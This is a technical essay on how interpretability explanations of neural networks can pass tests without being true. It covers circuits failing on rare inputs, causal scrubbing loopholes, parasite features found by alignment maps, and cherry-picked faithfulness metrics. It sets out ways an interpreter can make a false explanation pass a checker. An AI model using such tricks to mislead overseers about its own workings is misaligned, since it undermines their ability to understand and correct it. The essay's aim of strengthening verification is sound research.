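Bolukbasi and colleagues used about 625,000 sentences from four datasets and examined 25 randomly chosen neurons. Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the datasets. Two annotators both found a pattern in the top sentences for 80% of the neurons, but in only 14% of the randomly drawn sets of sentences, so the patterns were real. However, they also both found a pattern for 82% of random combinations of neurons. A clear pattern on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has a meaning of its own, and Bolukbasi and colleagues advised testing on several datasets.

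That work only observed activations. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, put the simplified account into the network and ran it. They trained small transformers to match 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep, then compressed the vectors that determine where the second layer attends. With these vectors reduced to four dimensions, the network still gave nearly the same answers as the original on bracket structures from training. On new structures, the original remained almost perfectly accurate, but the compressed network's answers diverged from it.

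A different simplification, which forced all attention onto a single position, stayed faithful on new structures but not on deeper nesting, where the simplified network did slightly better than the original. So a simplified account can underestimate or overestimate how well a network generalises. Friedman and colleagues also trained networks on Java code. When they simplified one attention head, the network kept 75% of its correct predictions of repeated words in Java, but as few as 61% in other programming languages. Deeper nesting within Java made no discernible difference. A checker who finds no difference under one kind of shift therefore still knows little about other kinds.

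In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the inputs within a task on which a circuit matches the full model worst. They tested three published circuits: the GPT-2 circuit for the sentences about Mary and John, one that completes "lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year, and one that names the next parameter in a Python function's documentation. For each circuit, they paired each of 1,000 test inputs with each of 1,000 inputs that supplied the replacement values, and measured the KL divergence between the outputs of the circuit and the full model on all million pairs.

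| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Function documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The Mary-and-John circuit did worst when John gave Mary a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suspect that romantic objects activate some part of the model outside the circuit. Their dataset had only eight possible objects, so other objects might be just as bad. The later-year circuit did much better, and its top answer matched the model's even on the ten worst pairs.

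In the documentation task, seven of the ten worst pairs took their replacement values from the same input, a function with a parameter called "file". The circuit then tended to predict "file" even though the test input didn't contain it. The choice of replacement inputs can therefore matter as much as the choice of test inputs. That choice also leaves these results somewhat open to dispute. The original Mary-and-John dataset paired sentences that differed only in their names, while uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso let the object and the place differ too. A defender of the circuit could say that nobody had claimed it would still work with those extra differences.

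### The model's own mistakes, and variants of the same task

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found large failures on ordinary inputs. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, they split the Mary-and-John sentences by whether GPT-2 answers them correctly. They tested one circuit found by hand and three found by automated methods, replacing everything outside each circuit with average activations. The circuits matched the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of its correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. There are only two names to choose from, so a circuit that doesn't reproduce an error gives the right answer instead. Most of these circuits are therefore nearly useless for explaining why the model fails.

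An average score barely reflects this, because the model is rarely wrong. On a separate set of 26,000 sentences, the model made 225 errors, and the handmade circuit reproduced 14.2% of them. If that circuit had matched every correct answer, it would have agreed with the model on more than 99% of the sentences. Yet much of what the circuit left out affected the model's answers. When Zhang and colleagues restored 63 of the missing combinations of attention head and position, the circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, and its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points.

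Part of the gap comes from the models' tendency to make mistakes on close calls, where a small disturbance can flip the answer, and not from faults in the circuits. When the researchers compared errors with equally close correct answers, the gap shrank on several science-question tasks, though it persisted for every Mary-and-John circuit. On the documentation task, one automated circuit reproduced errors slightly better than correct answers.

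Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of a task without changing the task itself. For 136 pairs of variants across three models, they tested whether the circuit from each variant also worked on the other. Both circuits worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In one task, the model reads which object is in which box and must name the contents of a given box. A circuit for retrieving the first object scored 0.93 on retrieving that object and 0.27 on retrieving the eighth, where 1 means that the circuit matches the full model.

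Mixing all the inputs into one broad dataset can mislead the checker, because a high score can hide the fact that one explanation is really two. Rai and colleagues tried a half-and-half mixture of addition and the box task. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, as good as or better than the circuits for each task alone. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box task, so the tasks appear to use different mechanisms, and the mixed circuit contained parts of both.

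A checker can also make the opposite error and take every difference between circuits as a sign of a new mechanism. *Certified Circuits* notes that swapping in equivalent examples can change which circuit a method discovers. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using words of different frequency. The circuits looked different, and those for rare words were larger. But circuits from one frequency band worked on the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the team also trained small networks that use two separate rules, and the tests found both. So a checker with new inputs should run the original explanation on them, rather than discover a new circuit and compare its diagram with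 the original.

### Drawing the inputs after the hypothesis is fixed

The obvious safeguard is for the checker to draw the test inputs and replacement inputs only after the interpreter has committed to the whole hypothesis. The interpreter then can't pick a dataset in which the wrong feature happens to fit, or tune the hypothesis to the particular examples. For this to work, the checker must be able to run the interpretation graph on new inputs to sort them into groups. Any redrawn version of the network must also match the original on those inputs.

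The interpreter needs to fix the scope at the same time. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues recommend specifying the model, layers, behaviour, tests and clear success criteria before applying any interpretability method. Joshi and colleagues also want researchers to state which interventions support a claim and under what conditions the claim should generalise. For the Mary-and-John circuit, this would mean stating which sentence patterns, names and objects the explanation covers, whether it covers the model's mistakes, and where the replacement values may come from. An interpreter who writes that the explanation covers "any object" can't later dismiss the necklace example as out of scope, and one who excludes romantic gifts tells readers about a gap in the explanation.

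To separate correlated features, the checker lists the features that could be mistaken for the claimed one and makes sure that the test inputs include every combination. For sentiment and topic, the checker uses four cells of equal size, one per combination, and scores each separately. Where natural examples are scarce, the checker can edit existing ones, for instance by rewriting a glowing film review as a glowing restaurant review. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations. The checker can instead take the features two at a time, which leaves 45 pairs with four cells each, or 180 cells. This is manageable because one input can fill a cell in every pair, but it misses confusions that only three or more features together would reveal. Some cells will stay empty because their combinations are impossible, such as a balanced string of parentheses that starts with a closing one.

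To test a claim about rare inputs, the checker needs to construct those inputs. The default method is rejection sampling, which draws inputs at random and discards those that don't fit. Suppose that each of the six names in Redwood Research's example appears in its position once in 1,000 texts, independently of the others. The checker would then need about 10^18 texts to find one with all six. Filling in a template with six slots produces a match immediately, and Redwood Research agrees that generating inputs in a way like this would solve the problem.

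But templates also produce narrow datasets. The Mary-and-John sentences, for example, use only eight objects. Using several templates and some paraphrases helps. The checker should also confirm that the intact network still shows the behaviour on the generated inputs, because an explanation of a behaviour can't be expected to hold where the behaviour is absent.

A true explanation can also fail on inputs it was never meant to cover. The circuit for the first box may correctly explain how the model retrieves the first object, even though it scores low on the eighth box. Bolukbasi and colleagues allow that a direction in BERT's activations may have a real meaning for one kind of text and none elsewhere. If the interpreter claimed to explain only the first box, the checker should record the failure as a limit of the explanation, but if the interpreter claimed to explain the whole task, the claim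 is false. Whether a narrow explanation is good enough depends on what the network will be used for, and the checker should make that judgement.

### Faults too rare to find by sampling

Choosing the inputs helps only if the checker has some idea where the explanation might fail. A weaker checker may have no idea and fall back on random draws from the inputs the explanation claims to cover. If the explanation fails on a fraction f of those inputs, n independent draws will miss every failure with probability (1 − f)^n.

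| How often the explanation fails | Chance that 10,000 samples miss it | Samples for a 95% chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | less than 0.01% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | about 3 million |

Testing an input on which the hypothesis fails is useful only if the checker notices the failure. One complete failure among 10,000 samples changes the average by a hundredth of a percent, so the checker has to look at the worst examples individually.

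The samples must also be independent. A million pairs built from 1,000 test inputs and 1,000 replacement inputs still contain only 1,000 test inputs, and a kind of sentence that occurs once in 10,000 will be missing from them 90% of the time. So uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso conservatively count their million pairs as 1,000 samples when estimating confidence in their main results. They also calculated that one version of their method needs 31,236 samples to put an upper bound on the divergence for 99.9% of inputs, with 99.9% confidence. That many samples is practical for a small model, but the bound doesn't cover the worst 0.1% of inputs, which would be a thousand requests a day for a system that handles a million.

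Searching for inputs on which the hypothesis fails can work better than sampling at random. The researchers found the trouble with romantic gifts, which nobody had predicted, by sorting the pairs by divergence and reading the worst ones to see what they had in common. A checker can repeat this, drawing more inputs like the worst ones each time. The method works only if a fault also appears on related inputs. If an explanation fails only on one exact phrase, testing similar phrases won't reveal the fault, and an interpreter who knows the phrase has no reason to mention it.

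Instead of sampling inputs, a checker can try to prove that a circuit's output stays within a set distance of the network's for every input in a region. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this by connecting the network and the circuit to the same input and running a verification program. The region is typically all images that differ only slightly from a given one. When they chose circuits by ordinary sampling, between 9.5% and 46.5% met this standard, depending on the dataset. When they required a proof at each step of the search, all of the circuits met it, and they were only slightly larger.

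On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the search took about 50 minutes per circuit instead of a quarter of a second, and verification of this kind doesn't yet scale to the largest models. The guarantee holds only within the region. Someone still has to supply the images that the program builds its proofs around, and any kind of image they didn't think to include remains untested.

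## Claims too vague or too flexible to fail

A hypothesis can pass on every input and in every comparison because no test could make it fail. This happens when an interpreter claims very little, or adjusts the description until it fits whatever the network contains.

### Hypotheses that permit almost no swaps

Redwood Research describes a hypothesis as an "intervention blacklist" that rules out certain swaps, and the checker makes all the others. Under the hypothesis that every detail of every activation matters, the checker can swap each input only for itself. The scrubbed network is then the same as the intact network, so the hypothesis, which is true but explains nothing, recovers 100% of the loss.

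Starting with a vague hypothesis is fine if the interpreter adds detail later. But detail tends to lower the score, as it did for the parenthesis network, so an interpreter rewarded only for the score has an incentive to keep the hypothesis vague.

A checker can measure how specific each claim is by counting the inputs it allows as replacements. Suppose the dataset has 1,024 inputs. If a node supposedly holds a yes-or-no feature that splits them evenly, the checker can draw a replacement from 512 inputs, and the claim uses one bit of information. A feature with 32 equally common values uses five bits and leaves 32 candidates. At ten bits, only the original input remains. Each extra bit halves the number of candidates, so two scores are comparable only if their hypotheses use about the same number of bits. The Redwood team considered giving hypotheses a budget of roughly this kind, but said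 it didn't know how to reward specific explanations.

### Naming a function without naming the method

A hypothesis can also permit many swaps and still omit how the network computes its answer. The team that scrubbed the 24 digit-sum orderings built a graph that takes two numbers from 1 to 9, divides 1 by each, and checks whether the first result is smaller. The hypothesis represented all these steps with one node that checks whether the first number is larger than the second. For positive numbers, the two checks always give the same answer, so the scrubbed loss was 0 over 10,000 resamples.

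The hypothesis is technically true, because it claims only that this part of the graph answers the question somehow. But a reader will probably picture an ordinary comparison and expect it to work on other numbers too. It fails for 2 and −1, where 2 is the larger number but the graph gives the wrong answer because 1/2 is not smaller than −1. The team concluded that an explanation is only as reassuring as the most malicious method that would fit it.

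A false claim is often easier to catch when it is more detailed. Suppose a network sorts four numbers by merge sort, which sorts each half of the list and then merges the halves. On the list 3, 1, 4, 2, one node holds the sorted first half, 1 and 3. The interpreter claims that the network uses selection sort, which repeatedly picks out the smallest remaining number, and that this node holds the smallest number in the list. This claim lets the checker replace the node's value with its value on any list whose smallest number is 1, such as 7, 5, 1, 6. On that list the node holds 5 and 7. Merging these with the 2 and 4 from the original second half gives 2, 4, 5, 7 instead of 1, 2, 3, 4, so the claim fails.

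The same remedy doesn't work for the graph with the divisions. Suppose the interpreter adds that one node holds the first number and another holds the second, when they actually hold the reciprocals. Two inputs have the same first number exactly when they have the same reciprocal of it, and likewise for the second, so both descriptions permit the same swaps and the loss stays at 0. Causal scrubbing tests which inputs are interchangeable at a node, so it can't detect that the network stores a number in another form. The form usually hardly matters, but here it causes the errors on negative numbers.

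### The licence to redraw the network

The sorting test worked because the disputed node was a real part of the network. Causal scrubbing doesn't require this. It lets the interpreter replace the network's graph with any extensionally equal one, so only the outputs have to match.

Honest researchers need some of this freedom. Suppose a neuron stores two features at once, as c·x₁ + d·x₂, and the network then squares the result:

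(c·x₁ + d·x₂)² = c²x₁² + d²x₂² + 2cd·x₁x₂

No part of the original network holds x₁ alone, so an interpreter can't make a claim about x₁ using the original graph. The redrawn graph has a separate node for each term, so the interpreter can claim that the first two terms explain the behaviour and that the third is interference between the features. The checker replaces the third term with its value on another input, and if the interference is random, the average loss barely changes. Researchers similarly write an activation as the part along one direction plus everything else in order to claim that the direction carries a feature.

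A lookup table that lists the network's answer to every input in the dataset is extensionally equal to the network. If the network never makes a mistake, the interpreter can even replace the whole graph with the number 0, because the graph includes the calculation of the loss, which is always 0. The Redwood team pointed out both rewrites itself, and answered that causal scrubbing checks whether an explanation is faithful and isn't meant to guarantee that the explanation describes a mechanism.

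Read literally, the rules allow an interpreter to redraw a network that runs merge sort as one that runs selection sort, because the outputs agree, and then to offer selection sort as the explanation. The explanation matches the redrawn graph node for node and passes perfectly, but the checker has tested nothing inside the real network.

To prevent this, the checker can require a formula that computes every node of the redrawn graph from named activations. It can also require each step of the rewrite to be an algebraic identity that holds for any activations, not only those in the dataset. These two rules exclude the lookup table and the substituted sorting method, but they still allow splitting a noise term e into e/2 + e/2, which is a valid identity and can hide the omission of a working part. They also don't help an opponent whose own redrawn graph is incompatible with the interpreter's.

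### Correspondences trained to fit

Once an interpreter may claim that a direction carries a feature, somebody has to choose the direction. Researchers usually leave this to a search for an alignment map, a reversible transformation of the activations that is supposed to put the claimed variable into coordinates of its own. The standard method, distributed alignment search, trains the map on interchange interventions:

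1. Run the network on two inputs, the base and the source, and apply the map to the activations at the chosen layer.
2. Replace the base's coordinates for the claimed variable with the source's.
3. Undo the map and let the network finish its run.
4. Compare the output with what the explanation predicts after the same swap, and adjust the map to reduce the difference.

The search therefore optimises interchange intervention accuracy, the same score that the interpreter later presents as evidence. Testing the map on new pairs of inputs guards against simple memorisation. But a powerful enough map could do the computation itself, and the interpreter would wrongly attribute that computation to the network.

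Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this can always happen if nothing limits the map. Their theorem covers any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text and digital images are.
- No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
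- In every layer, each possible output has at least one setting of the activations that produces it.
- The network has enough room to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, some map makes the network agree with the algorithm on every interchange intervention that uses real inputs. Roughly, this is because the activations identify the input, so the map can calculate any variable the algorithm uses and give it a coordinate. A swap then creates a combination of coordinates that no single input would produce, and the map can send this combination to any activations that lead to the algorithm's answer.

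The assumptions are not very demanding. Sutter and colleagues proved that the second holds almost surely for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their outputs.

Their experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. Before training, a small three-layer network for the matching task with two pairs of objects reached more than 80% interchange intervention accuracy under the most complex map. After training, linear maps found the claimed variables easily in the early layers and much less easily in the third. Non-linear maps found them almost perfectly in every layer, which removed the apparent evidence about where the network stores them.

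The researchers then tested Pythia, a family of small language models, on sentences like those about Mary and John. The algorithm's one internal variable recorded the order of the names. Non-linear maps aligned the algorithm almost perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but a map with eight layers aligned the algorithm with it nearly perfectly at every step, including step 0.

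For the matching task, the researchers also tried an algorithm that copies the whole first object into a variable, but all their maps stayed near 50%, which they attribute to the map being too small. More importantly, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that a search can find it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. When the training and test sentences about people contained different names, the learned map failed on the test sentences. The researchers see this kind of generalisation as a possible way to tell real understanding of a network from a memorised pattern.

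### Parasite features

Simpler maps and new words are not enough. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use. A parasite feature joins two unrelated directions in the activations, one that separates the inputs by some property and another that steers the output.

Their introductory thought experiment adds one neuron to a language model that chooses correctly between "is" and "are". The neuron records whether the subject of the sentence is masculine or feminine, but no later part of the model uses it. To illustrate with invented numbers, let g be the neuron's value, −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". Let n be the model's value for grammatical number, which produces "are" when it is above 0. All the subjects are singular, so n is −1 on every sentence.

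For a linear map that gives the claimed variable one coordinate, an interchange intervention works out as

new activation = base + [r · (source − base)] × w

The swap measures the difference between the two inputs along the direction r and moves the activation along the direction w. These directions must be the same under a rotation, but a general linear map requires only that r · w = 1. The interpreter can therefore measure gender, with r = (1, 0), and move gender and number together, with w = (1, 1).

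If the base is "man", at (−1, −1), and the source is "woman", at (1, −1), the difference along r is 2. The swap moves the base by 2 × (1, 1), to (1, 1), and the model continues with "are". If the base and source are exchanged, the activation moves from (1, −1) to (−1, −3), and the model continues with "is". The verb seems to depend on the subject's gender, although gender has no effect on the verb when the model runs normally.

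In this example, a rotation could move n by at most half the difference in gender, from −1 to 0, which would leave it exactly at the threshold. If n had started at −0.8, a rotation could have moved it across the threshold. Sutter and colleagues prove a separate result for rotations under stricter conditions.

For linear maps in general, they give three conditions that together guarantee a parasite. Some direction must separate the two groups of inputs by a margin, and some direction, not parallel to it, must steer the output past a threshold. The groups must also be compact enough:

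gap / spread > (maximum + threshold) / (2 × margin)

The margin is how far each group stays from zero along the separating direction, and the spread is the largest difference within a group. Along the steering direction, the gap is the shortest distance from the threshold to any activation on either side, and the maximum is the largest value that occurs.

Suppose the margin is 0.9, the spread 0.2, the threshold 0.5, the gap 0.5 and the maximum 1.5. A swap between groups must move the steering value by up to 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 to be sure of changing the output. The inputs differ by at least 1.8, so the map must amplify the difference by more than 1.11. A swap within a group must not change the output, which limits the factor to 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Any factor between these values works. With a spread of 0.5, the limit would be 1, and no factor would satisfy both requirements. The condition can be met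 even if the network does not connect the two directions.

### Gender, verbs and the carried one

Sutter and colleagues looked for parasites in real models with maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotated the activations and then applied a general linear map to two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, they trained these maps to make the subject's gender control the verb's number. The maps had strong effects in many layers, while pure rotations had weaker and less consistent effects.

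Nobody would seriously propose that rule, so finding it does little harm. The second experiment is more worrying because it concerns an explanation researchers had considered plausible. In 27 + 64, the last digits add to 11, so a person writes down 1 and carries 1 to the tens. A benchmark for interpretability methods had suggested that language models might store this carry as a variable. If they do, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

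Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, solves more than 99% of these additions, but rotations had failed to find the carry. The slightly more flexible maps found it with high accuracy. The researchers then removed the two-dimensional part of the activations that the map used:

| What the researchers removed at that layer | Accuracy on additions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1% |
| The two dimensions that supposedly hold the carry | 98.8% |
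| Two random dimensions, average of 10 trials | 99.12% (± 0.13) |

The supposed carry is nearly irrelevant to addition. The drop is slightly larger than for random dimensions, but far too small for a variable that decides the tens digit in many of the sums. However, language models sometimes compensate for missing parts, so a small drop doesn't prove that the model never used those parts.

In another control, the researchers trained maps that used the same information about the carry to change the answer by each number from 1 to 9, instead of by 10. Every version worked at least 96.6% of the time. No sensible method of addition changes the answer by 7 because the last digits produced a carry, so success with 10 is weak evidence that the model carries a one. The model may still have a carry variable in some non-linear form that these maps can't capture.

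They also made the topic of a sentence control its sentiment. Given "The concert was impressive and rewarding", swapping the topic between food and entertainment made the chosen sentiment word, "positive" or "negative", 37 times more probable relative to the other. The test sentences used nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training, which had exposed the earlier non-linear maps but didn't expose this linear one. That makes sense, since the model does have directions for topic and sentiment that also apply to new words, and the map is wrong in connecting them.

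### Whether a swap may use parts that the network ignores

Parasite features extend an older dispute, which Sutter and colleagues summarise. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described "interpretability illusions" that also combine two directions. One separates the inputs but has no effect on the output. The other is dormant, meaning that it doesn't vary between inputs but changes the output if something activates it. Swapping activations along a direction between the two produces the predicted effect. Makelov and colleagues called such explanations unfaithful because they rely on the part of the activations that the network ignores.

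Wu and colleagues replied that a real feature may lie partly in that ignored part. A network has no reason to store a variable only in directions that later layers use, so a correct swap may well change some values that don't matter. (Atticus Geiger co-wrote both papers.)

Wu and colleagues are right that using ignored directions doesn't prove an explanation false. Where the change in the steering direction comes from matters more. If the source and the base really differ in that direction, the swap transfers a difference that the network itself produced. In the example with "man" and "woman", n is −1 on both inputs and becomes 1 only after the swap, so the map created the change. A checker can look for such values, though Sutter and colleagues warn that a parasite may also produce values that the network often produces on other inputs.

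More than one explanation may also fit. XOR, for example, can be computed as "at least one but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", which are different sequences of steps with the same result. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites work by Méloux and colleagues that found several algorithms can fit one circuit and several circuits can fit one algorithm, whether the researcher starts from a proposed algorithm or from the network's components. A passing score therefore doesn't single out one explanation. Even if only one explanation fit, that wouldn't show it was correct, because the only map that fits may be a parasite.

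### What carries over to causal scrubbing

All these results concern interchange interventions, and none of the experiments used causal scrubbing. The claims that follow are inferred from the rules of causal scrubbing, not measured.

The interpreter can include any alignment map in a causal scrubbing hypothesis by redrawing the graph to apply the map and then immediately undo it, which leaves every output the same. The claimed variable then has its own node, and the rest of the activation is a remainder. An interchange intervention keeps the base input's remainder, but causal scrubbing replaces it with the remainder from a random input if the interpreter claims the remainder is unimportant.

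For the parasite that links gender to verbs, this makes a big difference. The map splits the activation into g and a remainder m, where m = n − g, so the network's value for grammatical number is n = g + m. On "man" sentences, m is −1 − (−1) = 0, and on "woman" sentences it is −1 − 1 = −2. The checker draws g from a sentence with the same gender as the reference and m from any sentence:

| Gender value | Remainder | Sum | Verb |
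|---|---|---|---|
| −1, from "man" | 0, from "man" | −1 | is |
| −1, from "man" | −2, from "woman" | −3 | is |
| 1, from "woman" | 0, from "man" | 1 | are |
| 1, from "woman" | −2, from "woman" | −1 | is |

The intact network always answers "is", which is correct because all the subjects are singular. If both genders are equally common, the scrubbed network is wrong a quarter of the time. In normal operation, the remainder cancels the false effect of gender, but random resampling breaks that cancellation. So causal scrubbing rejects a parasite that interchange interventions would accept.

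It doesn't reject every parasite, though. Suppose a network has finished an addition and stores the answer in one direction. Another direction records whether there was a carry, but nothing uses it any more. The interpreter splits the activation into two parts: the carry, and the answer minus 10 times the carry. For 27 + 64, these are 1 and 81. The interpreter then claims that the second part is important too, because it holds the sum of the tens digits (8) and the last digit of the answer (1).

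The checker can now take the remainder, 81, from 30 + 51, which also has tens digits that add up to 8 and an answer ending in 1. It can take the carry, 1, from 45 + 38. Together they give 81 + 10 = 91, which is correct, and every other permitted swap also gives the correct answer. The hypothesis recovers all of the loss, although the claim that later layers still have to add the carry is false.

The two cases differ in whether the interpreter accounts for the remainder. The gender parasite could also pass if the interpreter claimed that the remainder holds "number minus gender", but a reader would notice that this is odd. In the addition case, the remainder happens to look like a sensible step in the calculation. To pass causal scrubbing, the interpreter thus has to write the compensating part into the hypothesis, where a checker can read it, but the method can't test whether that part makes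 sense.

Unrestricted maps are probably a more serious problem. Such a map could send every combination of a claimed variable and a random remainder to activations that give the right output, so resampling would not hurt performance. Nobody has proved this for causal scrubbing, but the argument resembles the one behind the 2025 theorem. The results on random networks carry over less directly, because causal scrubbing tests whether the network's performance survives the swaps, and a network with random weights has hardly any performance to preserve.

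### What a checker can demand, and what it costs

A restriction on the map is the easiest rule to enforce. If the interpreter may use only individual neurons or rotations, the search has less freedom to construct a computation that the network doesn't perform. In the 2025 experiments by Sutter and colleagues, linear maps came close to a perfect fit only once the Pythia model was fully trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's performance. But the restriction assumes that networks store their variables in simple directions, and growing evidence suggests they don't always. A checker who accepts only rotations will reject some true explanations and, as the result on rotations shows, still accept some false ones. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is reason to believe the features are linear, and admit they have no general rule for other cases.

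If the checker sets no fixed limit on complexity, it can require a better score from an explanation with an elaborate map than from one with a simple map. Researchers tried several versions of this for probes, small models trained to read a property off a network's activations. Some limited how much a probe could memorise, some plotted accuracy against complexity, and some measured the total number of bits needed to describe the probe and its errors. They never agreed on how much extra accuracy should justify a given increase in complexity.

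A simple penalty on each adjustable number would do little to rule out parasites anyway. For activations with 4,096 values, a swap along one rotated direction takes 4,095 adjustable numbers. A parasite, which uses separate directions for measuring and moving, takes 8,190, so its penalty would be only twice as large. The penalty for an eight-layer non-linear map would be far larger.

Running the same search on a network with random weights shows how much of the score the map can produce on its own. If an explanation reaches 95% on the trained network and 80% on a random one, the 95% is much less impressive than it looks. The comparison is fair only if both searches use the same kind of map, the same amount of data and the same effort, so the interpreter has to share the search procedure as well as the result. The control requires at least one more search, and preferably several, because random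 networks differ. It probably misses many parasites, because they can rely on directions that exist only because of training, such as those for gender and grammatical number. The search may then fail on the random network and succeed on the trained one.

A better control for parasites is to keep the trained network and search it for an absurd variable. The changes of 1 to 9 in the addition experiment were tests of this kind, as was the rule about gender and verbs. If the search finds the absurd variable as easily as the claimed one, the score is not evidence for or against the claim, since a flexible search will find true variables as well as false ones. The checker has to think of suitable absurd variables, which is easy for addition but may be hard for behaviour the checker barely understands.

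Removing the claimed part tests whether the network needs it. This takes little effort, but it works only if the network shows the behaviour to begin with, so it could not be used for the invented rule about gender. A network with backups may also perform well without a part that it normally uses. A large drop in performance can wrongly suggest that the claimed part matters, because a parasite includes a steering direction that may be important for other reasons. In the example with g and n, removing both would destroy the model's ability to choose the verb, while removing only g would change nothing. The checker should therefore remove the direction that carries the claimed information separately from the direction that changes the output.

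Finally, the checker can demand more specific claims. An interpreter who says that a model stores a carry should also say which components compute it, which later components use it, and how. The checker can then scrub those connections in the network's own graph. If later layers never use the supposed variable, there is no connection to name. This requirement creates a lot of work for the interpreter and lowers the score of honest but incomplete explanations. It also makes explanations longer, so a weaker checker may be unable to follow them.

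For some tasks, a checker might test a claim about the method without following every step. Sun and Toneva compare two networks without needing a description of either one's method. They make variants of each network by changing only components outside its circuit, then check whether the network's activations are closer to its own variant's than to the other network's. If the two networks use the same method, either should be equally likely to be closer, and the score is near 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

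Sun and Toneva tried this on networks that decide whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four groups of networks used versions of sorting and two used counting, with 100 networks in each group, all at least 96% accurate. Different versions of sorting scored 0.43 against one another on average, while sorting scored 0.01 against counting. A checker who doubts that a network sorts could build one that does and compare the two. The checker would also need a reliable list of the components outside each circuit, which may have to come from the interpreter. The scores can also be hard to interpret. On the sentences about Mary and John, Pythia-160M resembled the medium-sized GPT-2 more than expected, given that earlier work had found different circuits in the two families. Sun and Toneva could only guess at the reason.

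## Picking the best-scoring hypothesis out of many

An interpreter can try many hypotheses and submit only the one with the highest score. That score will usually be too high, even if the interpreter proposed every hypothesis in good faith and ran every test correctly. Part of any score is luck, because it comes from a limited sample of inputs. Another part can come from faults in the score itself, such as cancellation. Picking the highest score favours hypotheses that benefit from either.

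### How much a search adds to a score

Suppose that a false hypothesis has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. An interpreter who tries 20 independent false hypotheses will find at least one that passes with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The same thing happens to scores. If all the candidates are equally good and their measured scores differ only through normally distributed noise, the best one still stands out, and by more the longer the search goes on:

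| Hypotheses tried | Chance that at least one false one passes | Expected best score, in standard deviations of noise above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 5 | 23% | 1.2 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.9 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 3.2 |

If every candidate truly recovers 80% of the loss and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 1,000 will score about 86.5%, then fall back to about 80% on new inputs. These figures assume independent tries. Twenty small variations on one idea tend to pass or fail together, so the real chance of a lucky pass is somewhere between 5%, the chance for a single try, and 64%, the chance for twenty independent tries.

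More test inputs reduce the effect of luck (four times as many halve it) but don't correct faults in the score. Suppose true quality, faults in the score and luck contribute independently to candidates' scores, with standard deviations of 2, 2 and 1 points. The combined standard deviation is √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3, and the best of 1,000 candidates scores about 9.7 points above the average. On average, 4.3 of those points come from quality, 4.3 from faults and 1.1 from luck, and testing on new inputs removes only the points from luck.

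### One circuit, many scores

The same hypothesis can get very different scores depending on how the interpreter measures it, so an interpreter can cherry-pick even with only one hypothesis. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed this for the GPT-2 circuit that handles the sentences about Mary and John. The circuit's discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. They measured this by replacing whole components with their average activations, only at the word positions where those components weren't part of the circuit.

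Miller and colleagues varied these choices. Scores rose substantially when they replaced individual connections instead of whole components, and the version closest to the original researchers' claim had a median score well above 100%. Scores fell when the replacements were activations from other inputs instead of average activations, and when they ignored word positions. Some combinations of these choices scored below 0%.

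The score even depended on whether the researchers averaged across sentences before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 on one sentence and by 0.5 on another, while the circuit does so by 3 and by 1. The averages are 2.25 and 2, so the circuit recovers 89%. But it recovers 75% on the first sentence and 200% on the second, which average 138%. The original researchers had averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they calculated the percentages first.

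Four choices with two options each give 16 scores for one circuit, and an interpreter can report the highest. Readers might not notice, because the seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues compared all used different methods. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) argues more broadly that evidence about circuits doesn't hold up when researchers switch to another defensible method. Researchers also seldom report how uncertain their circuits are, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), although small fluctuations in component scores can lead to very different circuits when the final components are picked.

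Some of these choices also change what the score measures. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The connection looks unnecessary under resampling, which leaves that information intact, but essential when it is set to zero, which destroys the information. Both results are correct, so the "best circuit" is undefined until the kind of ablation (replacement of activations) is specified.

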